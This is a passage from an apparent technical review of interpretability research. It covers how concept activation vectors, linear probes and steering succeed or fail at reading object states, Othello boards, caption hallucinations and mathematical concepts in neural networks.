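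This can change the sign of a result. For one class of artificial pictures, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured such disagreements by taking the fraction of layers whose TCAV score was above that of random CAVs, subtracting 0.5, doubling the result and taking the absolute value. A score of 1 means that all layers agree, and 0 that they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for the artificial pictures and 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But 23% and 14% of the individual scores, respectively, were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In these cases, one may be able to detect the concept at every layer and still not know whether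 its influence on the decision is positive or negative.

### The direction that separates best

Another problem is that the direction that best separates two sets of examples can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, *Navigating Neural Space*, 2022).

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the concept adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second, so the concept's own direction is (1, 0). The picture's brightness, which is unrelated to the concept, adds the same random amount to both entries. A classifier can cancel much of the brightness by subtracting the second entry from the first. If brightness has variance 4 and each entry also has independent noise with variance 1, the best separating direction is (5, −4), about 39 degrees away from (1, 0).

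This helps in reading the concept because the score is less noisy, but it can give the wrong sign for the concept's influence. For example, if a class score equals the first entry plus twice the second, adding the concept raises the score by 1, but the sensitivity along (5, −4) is 5 − 8 = −3. TCAV would wrongly show the concept counting against the class.

Pahde and colleagues therefore predict each entry of the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. With two labels, the result is proportional to the difference between the two average activations, which is also the usual way to compute concept vectors in language models. In the example, this gives (1, 0), apart from sampling error.

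They tested both kinds of vector on pictures in which they controlled the concept, so they could compare each picture's activation with that of a matched picture without the concept. In the network VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction at every layer tested, but the classifier's vector separated the examples better. They also used pictures of artificial birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wing, so the network had to rely on that part. For the wing in VGG16, the classifier's vector gave a negative overall sensitivity when the correct value was positive.

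The choice also affected attempts to control the network. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to some skin photographs, and VGG16 learned to use the timestamps as a shortcut. They then retrained the network to be less sensitive to the timestamp's CAV. The share of the decision that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of averages, but only to 54% with the best of the classifier vectors. In two other networks, none of the vectors had much effect on this measure.

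Using the difference of averages corrects only the vector's direction. Subtracting the average for random pictures from the average for pictures of open doors still compares pictures by whether they contain a door, not by whether the door is open. Pahde and colleagues also note that classifier vectors may still be better for deciding whether a picture contains a concept.

### Models that predict through named concepts

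A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts, then calculates its answer from them. For a bird, it might predict "black throat" and "long bill" before choosing a species. A person can inspect these predictions and correct any that are wrong. The standard version needs training pictures with a 0-or-1 label for every concept (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2022, *Concept Embedding Models*). A post-hoc version avoids this requirement by building CAVs in an existing network. It projects each activation onto the CAVs to get the concept values, and a final linear layer turns these into a score for each species.

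Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) evaluated the post-hoc version in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, using about 11,800 pictures of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts. They ranked the concepts in each picture by the magnitude of *θu*, which is the concept's weight for the predicted species (*θ*) multiplied by its value in the picture (*u*). For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the highest-ranked concept was "white throat", and "black throat" was also in the top five.

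The concept existence metric is the fraction of the top *l* concepts that appear in the picture's labels. On the whole test set, the metric was 49.3% for the top concept and 41.2% for the top five. For correctly classified pictures, it was 55.4% and 45.8%.

When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by *u* alone, the top one was in the picture's labels 84.3% of the time. Much of the error therefore appears once *u* is multiplied by the weights, *θ*, and doesn't show that the CAVs misread half the pictures. One possible reason is that *u* and *θ* can both be negative. A negative *u* for "white throat" multiplied by a negative weight would correctly support "American redstart", because the bird's throat is not white. But a list that shows only the concept's name would present this correct calculation as evidence of a white throat. The published ranking does not establish how often this happens.

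Aysel and colleagues also measured whether the model locates concepts correctly. They made a heatmap for each concept by weighting the network's last feature maps, which preserve positions in the picture, by the entries of the concept's CAV. Their concept location metric is the fraction of the top *l* concepts for which the labelled centre pixel of the relevant body part lies in the most active region of the heatmap. They defined this region as the fraction *α*/12 of pixels with the highest values, for *α* = 1, 3 or 6. They evaluated the 89 concepts that correspond to one of 12 body parts.

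| Most active region | Top concept | Top 3 | Top 5 | Region chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the picture (*α* = 1) | 13.3% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 of the picture (*α* = 3) | 33.4% | 32.2% | 31.8% | 25% |
| 1/2 of the picture (*α* = 6) | 59.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 50% |

The first three columns of percentages use the ranking by *θu*. The last column is our calculation of how often randomly chosen pixels would include the centre. The heatmaps include it only slightly more often. Even a perfect result would not show that the model detects values such as white or black, because "white throat" and "black throat" share a centre pixel, so a heatmap for "white throat" that highlights a black throat would count as correct.

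### Giving each concept two states

One response is to represent the false state of a concept explicitly. For each concept, the model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computes a vector *c⁺* for when the concept is true and another, *c⁻*, for when it is false. It estimates the probability *p* that the concept is true from both vectors, and passes on the mixture

*c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻*

If the model gives "black throat" a probability *p* of 0.1 but an expert can see that the throat is black, the expert sets *p* to 1. The mixture then changes from 0.1*c⁺* + 0.9*c⁻* to *c⁺*. During training, the model randomly replaces some of its probabilities with the true labels, so that the later layers learn to respond to such corrections.

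This design lets a person change a concept's state, and researchers can test whether the correction improves the final answer. The training labels and the architecture create the two states, so the design does not show that an ordinary network has them. *c⁻* also does not necessarily represent the opposite value, because "not a black throat" includes pictures where the throat isn't visible.

The two vectors can also contain information unrelated to the concept. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Concept-SAE* by rebuilding a network's activations from two-state vectors for facial features. They divided the reconstruction error in the background by the error on the face. At an early layer the ratio was 1.019, so the vectors preserved the background about as well as the face. The ratio for their own method was 1.472, but that method had an advantage because it was trained on the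 location of each concept as well as its presence.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapt the two states to graded values in *ConceptM3oE*, a model for classifying brain tumours. For a feature such as necrosis (dead tissue), the positive vector represents evidence for a higher degree and the negative vector evidence for a lower one. Training pushes *p* towards a target between 0 and 1, so *p* can represent more than presence. But the model also adds a residual term to the mixture, which lets other information from the slide affect the diagnosis without passing through *p*. *p* could therefore match the degree of necrosis while the diagnosis depends on something else. Testing this would require changing *p* while holding the residual term fixed and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

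## Open or closed: tests on the physical states of objects

Researchers depend on human labels for the true value of each attribute in photographs of birds or skin lesions. Games and artificial stories don't need these labels, because a simulator can record whether a chest is open after every sentence. Researchers can then compare a probe's reading with the actual state, even if no sentence mentions it.

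### Stories with a simulator behind them

Li and colleagues took their labels from TextWorld, a program that generates text-adventure games. A proposition such as open(chest) is labeled true if it holds in every situation consistent with the text so far, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. The "unknown" label distinguishes a chest that must be closed from one that could be open or closed.

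The probe takes two inputs, the language model's average activation over all mentions of the chest and its average activation for a sentence expressing the proposition. It combines these two vectors into a score for each label, and each score is linear in either vector when the other is fixed.

"You close the chest" is a good test because it makes open(chest) false without containing the word "open". By matching "close" with "closed", a probe could detect only that closed(chest) is now true, not that open(chest) is now false. About half of the actions in these games share no words with any proposition. A probe might still learn that "close" goes with "not open", so events that don't name the attribute are a harder test. For example, taking the only key out of a chest makes the chest empty.

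Besides the baseline that always guesses the most frequent final state, Li and colleagues used one that assumes nothing has changed since the start. They ran both baselines on TextWorld and on the texts about beakers of liquid. The table gives the percentages for T5, with an untrained network for reference.

| Method | TextWorld: objects and pairs | TextWorld: complete states | Beakers: single beakers | Beakers: complete states |
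|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 96.9 | 53.8 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| Most frequent final state | 81.8 | 1.8 | 32.4 | 0 |
| No change | 74.1 | 9.7 | 62.7 | 0 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 74.5 | 11.3 | 64.9 | 0.4 |

The "no change" row shows that 62.7% of the beakers end as they began. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that later work by Kim and Schuster found that most of the probe's accuracy came from trivial cases. As a rough check from the table, even if the probe was right about every unchanged beaker, it was also right about at least (75.5 − 62.7)/37.3, or 34%, of those that changed. This is evidence that T5 tracks some changes, but much weaker evidence than the 75.5% figure suggests.

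Li and colleagues also tested where in the text an object's state could be read. The activations for one beaker's description contained little information about another beaker. In TextWorld, however, the probe did almost as well when it used mentions of a different, randomly chosen object. It was right for 93.2% of objects and pairs, compared with 94.6% when it used the correct object. The activations for "old key" thus contain information about whether the chest is open. This probe can still assign the state to the chest because the proposition it receives names the chest. A simpler probe that tested for "open" at the word "key" might attribute the chest's state to the key.

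### A running record or a late calculation

The part of T5 that Li and colleagues probed processes the whole text at once, so the activations for a beaker's first mention can reflect everything that happens to it later. Most current language models process text from left to right, so later words cannot change the activations of earlier ones. Such a model could update a record of every object's state after each sentence, or it could collect the relevant facts only when it reaches a question.

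*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tested these possibilities with Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then adds, removes or moves objects, and ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained three kinds of linear probe on the activation for the final "the":

- global probes, which predict which box an object is in, if any
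- local probes, which predict whether an object is in the box that the last sentence asks about
- mention probes, which predict whether the text mentions an object at all

If the model kept a running record of what each box contains, the global probes should succeed. In CodeLlama, their accuracy on mentioned objects stayed below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5, and the mention probes were also accurate. The model therefore had easily readable information about which objects the text mentioned and what the box in question contained, but little about the contents of the other boxes.

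The researchers also looked for a step-by-step calculation within the final token. If the model applied the changes one after another, probes for earlier states of the box should do best in earlier layers, but the researchers found no such pattern. The model seems to gather the relevant facts in parallel once it has identified the relevant box.

These were linear probes at a few positions, so the model may hold a record in some other form. But the result suggests that a probe can also fail because the model has not yet computed the state. A monitor that looked for the contents of Box 5 while the model was completing a sentence about Box 1 would probably miss them, even if the model could list them correctly when asked.

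A model that calculates an object's state late can also give good answers. Drożdż and Heilbron tested models and 48 people on short stories in which characters carry objects around. When asked to write down where an object ended up, people were right 87.2% of the time for the simplest stories and 65.0% for the most complex ones they read. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% at every level. Even a model with 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy when Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong endings. The models also handled stories with invented words for the objects, so familiar associations, such as milk with a fridge, cannot explain the results. But a model might often succeed by finding the last sentence that moves the object, without any record of the whole scene.

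### Removing the hat from the wrong box

The box texts also show what can go wrong when a state belongs to a particular pair of things. For example, "Remove the jar from Box 2" changes the relation between the jar and Box 2, but it should not affect jars in other boxes.

The researchers trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". In a sentence describing an object's removal from a box, the probes could predict "removed" from the activation at either the object's name or the box's number. The researchers then erased this information at one of the two positions by deleting the part of the activation that the probe uses.

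Erasing the removal label at the object's name made CodeLlama list the removed object again. A probe can read the label at the box's number, but erasing it there did not affect whether the model listed the object. The model therefore uses the label attached to the object, apparently without regard to the box.

If so, removing an object from one box should make the model leave it out of every box. Earlier tests could not reveal this error because each object appeared in only one box. The researchers wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds of text that could reveal it. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

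| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the label brought back the missing hat in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. It worked in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with the peach, probably because the model also has to get the order of events right in that case.

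This is strong evidence about binding, because the researchers predicted the errors from the model's internals before testing for them. The larger model made fewer errors in all three situations and almost none with the peach, so the mechanism may matter less in more capable models. When an object is added, the models do keep track of the box. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, find the earlier mention of the box and pass on the position of its object in the text. Other heads use this position to retrieve the object's name.

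### Black and white, or mine and yours

A probe can also miss a state because the researcher chose the wrong values for it. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to continue lists of Othello moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, while the best non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

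In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probes but changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%.

Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *p* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then *m = cp* is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose the network stores *m* along one direction and *p* along another. To recover the colour, a probe has to calculate *c = mp*. A linear probe cannot do this, because no weighted sum of *m* and *p* equals their product. A black disc scores +1 along the first direction on black's turns and −1 on white's, so its average score is about zero. A non-linear probe can learn to multiply *m* and *p*.

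This account also explains the accuracy of the original linear probes. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, which is close to the actual results. The linear probes had probably detected the presence of a disc but not its colour, although the network encoded each square's state linearly.

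Nanda and colleagues also showed that adding the new directions to the network's activations changes its predictions. They added the "mine" direction for a square at every layer to turn an opponent's disc there into the player's own, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same advantage for "mine" and "yours". Its linear probes reached up to 99.5% accuracy and worked even on a single-layer network.

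Othello is an unusually easy case for binding because the probe has separate directions for each of the 64 squares, so each disc is tied to its square. But a story can introduce any number of objects, and a network cannot reserve a direction for each possible combination of object and state. The board also doesn't explain everything the Othello network does. Late in the game, the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board. It may be using a shortcut, since almost any empty square is a legal move by then.

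### What image models answer

Most tests of physical states in images measure a model's answers. A wrong answer does not show that the state is absent inside the model, because the model may compute the state correctly and make the error afterwards. Drożdż and Heilbron's stories are an example from text. Training OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their accuracy on written answers by up to 52.4 percentage points, but it did not improve the probabilities they gave to the right endings. Before this training, the models evidently had information that they could not express as an answer.

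Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, tested nine models that combine images and text. Their dataset, ChangeIt-Frames, contains 25,735 pictures from instructional videos of irreversible changes, such as slicing an apple or melting chocolate. For each picture, a model had to choose the correct description from ten. In the harder version, the wrong descriptions included close alternatives such as "solid chocolate" and "chocolate that is not melted".

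CLIP is a widely used model that scores how well a text matches a picture. In the harder version, it chose a description with the right object 92.5% of the time but the right state only 40.8% of the time, so in about 52% of the pictures it chose the right object in a wrong state. The wording may explain part of the difficulty, since a model that ignores "not" could match "chocolate that is not melted" to melted chocolate. With simpler alternatives, CLIP chose the right state 61.4% of the time.

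CLIP has trouble with binding, meaning that it can detect "sliced" and "apple" in a picture without connecting them, but this does not explain most of these errors. Newman and colleagues tested binding by giving the model separate crops of each object. On artificial scenes, where CLIP had to distinguish "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere", cropping raised accuracy on new combinations from 31.4% to 96.5%. On ChangeIt-Frames, it made almost no difference. Accuracy with the simpler alternatives went from 65.5% to 64.2% on a hand-checked subset.

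They also plotted CLIP's internal vectors on a two-dimensional map. Descriptions clustered by object rather than by state, and pictures of raw and cooked bacon did not form separate groups. This is weak evidence that the state is missing, because a two-dimensional map can easily lose a direction that separates the states. In our door example, open and closed doors had a cosine similarity of 0.8, yet one direction separated them perfectly. A linear probe trained on the two states would be a better test.

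### The same answer for both photographs

Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, used something close to minimal pairs. They selected 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos, such as a cabinet before and after someone opens it, and set three tasks:

- choose the right description for each photograph, from the same two options
- choose the right photograph for each description
- choose the right description of the change, from four options

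Random guessing would get each task right for 25% of the pairs, and all three right for 1.6%. GPT-4o, the best of the eight models, got all three right for 10.9% of the pairs. Four of the six models with downloadable weights scored below the 1.6% expected from guessing. GPT-4o did better on positions, such as open and closed (17.4%), than on functions, such as on and off (5.6%).

Scoring by pairs reveals a failure that is not visible in ordinary accuracy. One model, NVILA, chose the right photograph 50.3% of the time but got both choices right for only 0.7% of the pairs. It must have given the same answer to both questions almost every time, which guarantees one right answer and one wrong one. Across the models, repeated answers like these accounted for 92.7% of the incorrect predictions in the first two tasks.

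Ukai and colleagues then checked whether the models' outputs still reflected the difference. For each pair of photographs, they compared the probability a model gave to answer A for each photograph. They assigned A to the photograph with the higher probability and B to the other. The table shows the percentage of pairs with both descriptions right, before and after this change.

| Model | Model's own answers | Answers reassigned within the pair |
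|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 31.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.3% | 73.3% |
| NVILA | 22.5% | 72.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 30.5% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 25.7% | 53.5% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 21.0% | 52.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

Guessing now succeeds half the time, because there are only two ways to assign the answers within a pair, so the comparison is less dramatic than it looks. Llama 3.2 Vision and VideoLLaMA3 are barely above that level. The top three models are far above it, so they carry information about the state right up to their output. But their preference for one answer is stronger than the effect of the state, as in a detector with a reasonable AUC and a badly placed threshold.

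### From photographs to videos

Tests on models from 2026 have moved towards video. For *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 questions that require more than one frame to answer, such as where a hidden object is after someone shuffles three cups. People scored 90.5 out of 100, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4. Letting the model reason for longer did not raise its score.

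For a few simple tasks, Yu and colleagues replaced the video with a written account of each event. The models then solved the tasks almost perfectly, so they could update states correctly from text. When reasoning in writing about the videos, the models made three kinds of error: they misidentified an event, lost track of which object was which, or failed to update the state after an event. Losing track of the cup that hides the object is a binding error, because the model attaches the right state to the wrong cup. These questions require much more than telling an open door from a closed one, so the low scores do not show that current models fail at that simpler task.

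Videos also offer a shortcut, since a model can infer that a door is opening from a hand pulling the handle, without taking the door itself into account. *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026) found that existing models for first-person video rely more on hands than on objects. A model trained in the study to use both matched or outperformed two comparable models on every STATUS Bench task, with a notable gain in identifying changes of state. A model can therefore name the action correctly and still be unreliable at identifying the object's state.

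### Mentioning an object and claiming that it is there

An object has to exist before it can be open or closed, and common checks on image captions often misjudge whether objects exist. These checks look for hallucinations, which are objects that a caption describes but the picture does not contain. They usually treat any mention of an object as a claim that it is in the picture.

Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 mentions of objects from captions by five models. They identified four ways of naming an object without claiming that it is present:

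- negation, as in "no cars are visible"
- purpose, as in "a bench for people to sit on"
- depiction, as in "a painting of a ship"
- hedging, as in "possibly a remote control"

CHAIR, a standard measure that compares the named objects with a list of what is in the picture, counted about half of these mentions as hallucinations. So did THRONE, which uses a language model to check whether the caption implies that each object exists. THRONE made errors on 0–14% of negations, compared with 30–68% for CHAIR, but it did worse on depictions. For the four newer captioning models, Hsu and colleagues estimate that 28–37% of the objects CHAIR counts as hallucinated are mentions of this kind. A model could improve its score just by using fewer negations and hedges.

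Probes on the captioning models' activations had the same problem. Hsu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the correct claims. At that threshold, a probe on a middle layer flagged 51–63% of the mentions that made no claim. Its training examples help explain this. They were all claims about present or absent objects, so the probe, like the concept activation vectors, was trained without examples of the distinction it was later supposed to make.

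Adding the missing examples helped more for some models than for others. For LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the five, about 100 examples reduced the trained probes' error rate to 4–6%. For the newer models, a similar improvement took five to ten times as many examples, and the probes then caught fewer real hallucinations. With captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, one detector caught 51% of them, down from 64%.

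Hedged mentions were the hardest to correct. In the newer models, the middle-layer probe flagged 73–83% of them when the object was absent, but only 43–47% when it was present. So the probe was responding partly to whether the object was in the picture, even when the caption made no claim about it. Some of this information was in the wording alone, because a language model that never saw the picture could also partly separate the two cases.

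## Mathematical concepts: a test against exact definitions

Mathematical concepts have exact definitions. The integers either meet the definition of a field or they don't, whereas deciding whether a hedged caption claims that an object is present takes some judgement. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part* (Gangloff, 2026) uses this exactness to test concept vectors, which researchers have mostly applied to vaguer concepts such as emotions and character traits. A concept vector is the mean activation on texts about a concept minus the mean on other texts, so it is a presence comparison.

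### The concepts and the texts

Gangloff assembled 201 mathematical concepts, of which 101 are structures, such as group, ring and metric space. The rest are techniques (e.g. induction), constructions (e.g. the quotient ring), theorems, properties (e.g. associativity) and 18 particular objects (e.g. the integers).

The structures form a graph, with an arrow from one structure to another if every instance of the first is also an instance of the second. Every field is a ring, for example, so the arrows eventually lead from "field" to "ring", which makes "ring" an ancestor of "field". The distance between two structures is the number of steps on the shortest path between them, ignoring the arrows' direction.

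The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Its instructions were not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did so anyway. Gangloff ran the texts through four other models, mainly R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B, two reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and stored the activation at the last token of each text. The vector for "ring" is then

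*v*(ring) = *μ*(ring) − *μ*(all)

where *μ*(ring) is the mean activation on the ring texts and *μ*(all) is the average of these means over all the concepts. Subtracting a single set of comparison texts, which is more common, worked less well. With generic mathematical texts as the comparison, the vectors for different concepts in R1-Qwen-7B had a mean cosine similarity of 0.73, because they shared a large common part.

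As a baseline, Gangloff built vectors in the same way from the texts' words alone. The baseline counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each text, gives more weight to those that few other texts contain, and compresses the weighted counts into 512 numbers.

In most layers, the concept vectors separate texts about their concept from all other texts with an average AUC of 0.72–0.79, which counts as success by the usual standard. The word statistics reach 0.98, so this success does not show that the vectors capture anything beyond vocabulary.

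### Closeness without direction

A text about fields is also about rings, so it should score fairly high on the "ring" vector. To measure this, Gangloff defines the ratio *r*(field → ring) as the field texts' average score on the "ring" vector divided by the ring texts' average score on it. A ratio of 1 means the field texts score as high as the ring texts, and 0 means they score like the average text.

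Gangloff tested two consequences of inclusion:

- containment: a structure's texts should score higher on its ancestors than on unrelated structures at the same distance
- directionality: *r*(field → ring) should be higher than *r*(ring → field), because a text about rings is usually not about fields

Neither containment nor directionality was distinguishable from chance. Across four models and three layers, the AUC for containment was 0.49–0.55, directionality held for 54–59% of the 520 pairs of a structure and its ancestor, and every 95% interval included chance.

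Distance, however, had a clear effect. In R1-Qwen-7B, the average ratio for ancestors fell from 0.42 at distance three to 0.26 at distance five, and the ratio for unrelated structures also fell. The word statistics showed the same decline. Once Gangloff removed the part of the ratios that word statistics explain, the remainder no longer fell with distance.

The intervals are wide, so these results are evidence against a strong effect of inclusion but don't rule out a weak one. For containment in R1-Qwen-7B, the interval was 0.43–0.66, and the average ratio was higher for ancestors than for unrelated structures at each distance (for example, 0.34 against 0.22 at distance four). The artificial texts probably don't explain these results, since a smaller test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a containment AUC of 0.50–0.54. The use of the last token might explain them, since averaging the activations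 over a whole text raised the AUC for separating concepts to 0.95–0.97, although much of that gain came from vocabulary.

The formula helps explain why direction is hard to find. Apart from a small correction, *r*(field → ring) is the dot product *v*(field)·*v*(ring) divided by the squared length of *v*(ring). The dot product is the same in both orders, so *r*(field → ring) and *r*(ring → field) can differ only if the vectors have different lengths. Park and colleagues' geometric theory predicts such a difference, because it treats a specific concept's vector as the general concept's vector plus a perpendicular part. If the squared lengths were 4 for the "ring" vector and 5 for the perpendicular part, the ratios would be 4/4 = 1 from field to ring and 4/9 = 0.44 from ring to field.

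Nava and Wyart's idealised model of word co-occurrence predicts no difference. In the model, dot products depend only on distance in the hierarchy, and every word is at distance 0 from itself, so all the vectors have the same length. The ratio would then be the same in both orders, and an ancestor would score no higher than an unrelated structure at the same distance. Gangloff's results look much like this, although the theory is about single words rather than texts.

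Averages can also miss relations in everyday hierarchies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tested whether the activation for a name such as "Tokyo" reveals its parent category in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors made by averaging the activations of each parent's members identified the right parent 40% of the time. Vectors based on how the model computes the parent from the member identified it 75% of the time.

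Some mathematical definitions differ by a single requirement. An abelian group is a group whose operation is commutative (the order of the two elements doesn't matter), and a commutative ring is a ring whose multiplication is commutative. If one direction represented commutativity, the vectors for "abelian group" minus "group" and "commutative ring" minus "ring" would be roughly parallel. Gangloff compared 21 such pairs, covering six requirements. Differences for the same requirement had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.03–0.06, compared with 0.17 for word statistics. Noise probably lowers the first figure, because vectors from two halves of a concept's texts agree only moderately (about 0.70), and subtracting similar noisy vectors leaves relatively more noise.

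### The integers and S₃

Asking whether a group is abelian is like asking whether a door is open, because both questions concern the value of an attribute. The integers with addition form an abelian group because order doesn't change a sum, as in 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. The symmetric group S₃ consists of the six ways to rearrange three things. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but making the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so S₃ is a group but not an abelian one. Gangloff calls this a near miss, an object that belongs to a parent of the structure but not to the structure itself.

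Texts about S₃ scored significantly higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers. Gangloff's explanation is that people usually introduce non-commutative groups with S₃, so texts about it tend to involve commutativity. If so, the vector responds to commutativity as a topic, whether or not the group is commutative. Negation also made little difference. "The integers are not a field" scored about the same on the "field" vector as "the integers are a field".

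Gangloff also scored objects on the vectors of many other structures in algebra, graph theory and topology. The average AUC for separating members of a structure from other objects in the same area was 0.44–0.67, no better than with word statistics.

The concept vectors showed a similar limit when the two models solved competition problems. They detected which techniques a solution used with an AUC of 0.74–0.80, even though some solutions never named the technique. Word statistics did equally well (0.78–0.80), because a solution that uses induction without naming it still contains phrases such as "base case". The strength of the signal did not predict whether the answer was correct. A monitor built from these vectors could therefore detect that a model is using induction, but not whether it is doing so properly.

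### What the models encode

To find out whether the models lacked the information, Gangloff trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones, such as "S₃ is not an abelian group" and "S₃ is an abelian group". For each structure, the training data contained only statements about other structures, so the probe could not learn a list of members. On statements about members and near misses, its AUC was about 0.85 in R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 in R1-Qwen-32B. The same probe trained on word counts reached only 0.20.

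The probe might have succeeded by recognising objects that belong to many structures. To test this, Gangloff averaged the activations for each object over all the structures, which removed the information about any particular structure. The AUC fell to 0.41–0.43, so the probe relies on both the object and the structure. It probably uses a general direction for truth, which the next section examines.

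This is strong evidence that the models encode membership but the concept vectors do not capture it. The larger model's probe was also much better than the smaller model's, while its concept vectors stayed near chance. Both models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, but the comparison suggests that a more capable model would not necessarily have better concept vectors.

### Changing the texts, the token and the reference

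Gangloff then built two other vectors for each structure. The statement vector is the mean last-token activation for statements about members, such as "the integers are an abelian group", minus the mean for similar statements about non-members. The question vector is the same difference for questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?", but with activations taken at the last token of the object's name, before the structure appears. Gangloff excluded statements and questions about the object under test from both vectors.

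The table gives the AUC for separating members from non-members in R1-Qwen-32B.

| Test material | Concept vector | Statement vector | Question vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about each object | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

All three vectors are differences between two averages, so averaging cannot explain why the concept vector fails. The cause must lie in the choice of texts, token or reference. The reference determines whether the comparison is one of presence or of value. The concept vector is computed by subtracting an average over all concepts, which makes it a presence comparison, while the other two use an average over non-members and so compare values.

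Gangloff changed several of these choices at once and did not measure their separate effects. The statement and question vectors both use non-members as the reference, but the question vector does better on texts about the objects. This suggests that a value comparison helps, but that the choice of texts and token also matters. A mathematical property may be easiest to read at the name of the object that has it, whereas an emotion usually runs through a whole text.

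The improved vectors still failed most of the hardest tests. Gangloff wrote six minimal contrasts, each with a structure, a member and a near miss, such as the integers and S₃ for "abelian group", or the rational numbers and the integers for "field". In the longer texts about these objects, the concept vector and the two improved vectors each got at most two of the six contrasts clearly right.

Two successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate from about 4% to 78%, so this result is a poor estimate of how often the vectors would fail. It does show that a high average AUC doesn't guarantee success on a particular near miss. The truth probe got at least 66 of 72 comparisons right when it used statements about the same objects. A statement names both the object and the structure, but a general text about S₃ doesn't particularly require the model to encode, at its last token, whether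 S₃ is abelian. The vectors may therefore fail on these texts partly because the model's activations don't contain that information.

### Steering in a narrow range

Researchers often validate a concept vector by checking whether steering with it makes a model write more about the concept. Gangloff added and subtracted the vectors of 12 parent structures while models continued texts about a more specific structure. The experiments also covered 53 concepts and 40 everyday prompts, such as "How many seconds are in a week?"

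The intensity *α* is the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation. To measure the effect, Gangloff ran the finished text through the unmodified model and projected the average activation onto the concept vector. In R1-Qwen-32B, this score followed the direction of steering only when *α* was between 0.15 and 0.55. In R1-Qwen-7B, the range was 0.36–0.55 for adding the vector and 0.24–0.55 for subtracting it. Weaker steering had no visible effect, and much stronger steering made the text incoherent.

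Even within this range, steering changed the text little. Gangloff asked another language model to judge whether the steered or the unsteered text was more about the concept. On everyday prompts, inserting one real sentence about the concept, without its name, raised the projection score by 0.15 standard deviations and produced a net preference of 0.33 from the judge, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised the score more, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge's net preference was at most 0.01.

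Steering had a clearer effect when the text was already on a related topic. In R1-Qwen-7B, adding the parent's vector raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.33. The judge did not detect the additions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because, in these texts, the judge also failed to detect real sentences about the parent unless they contained its name.

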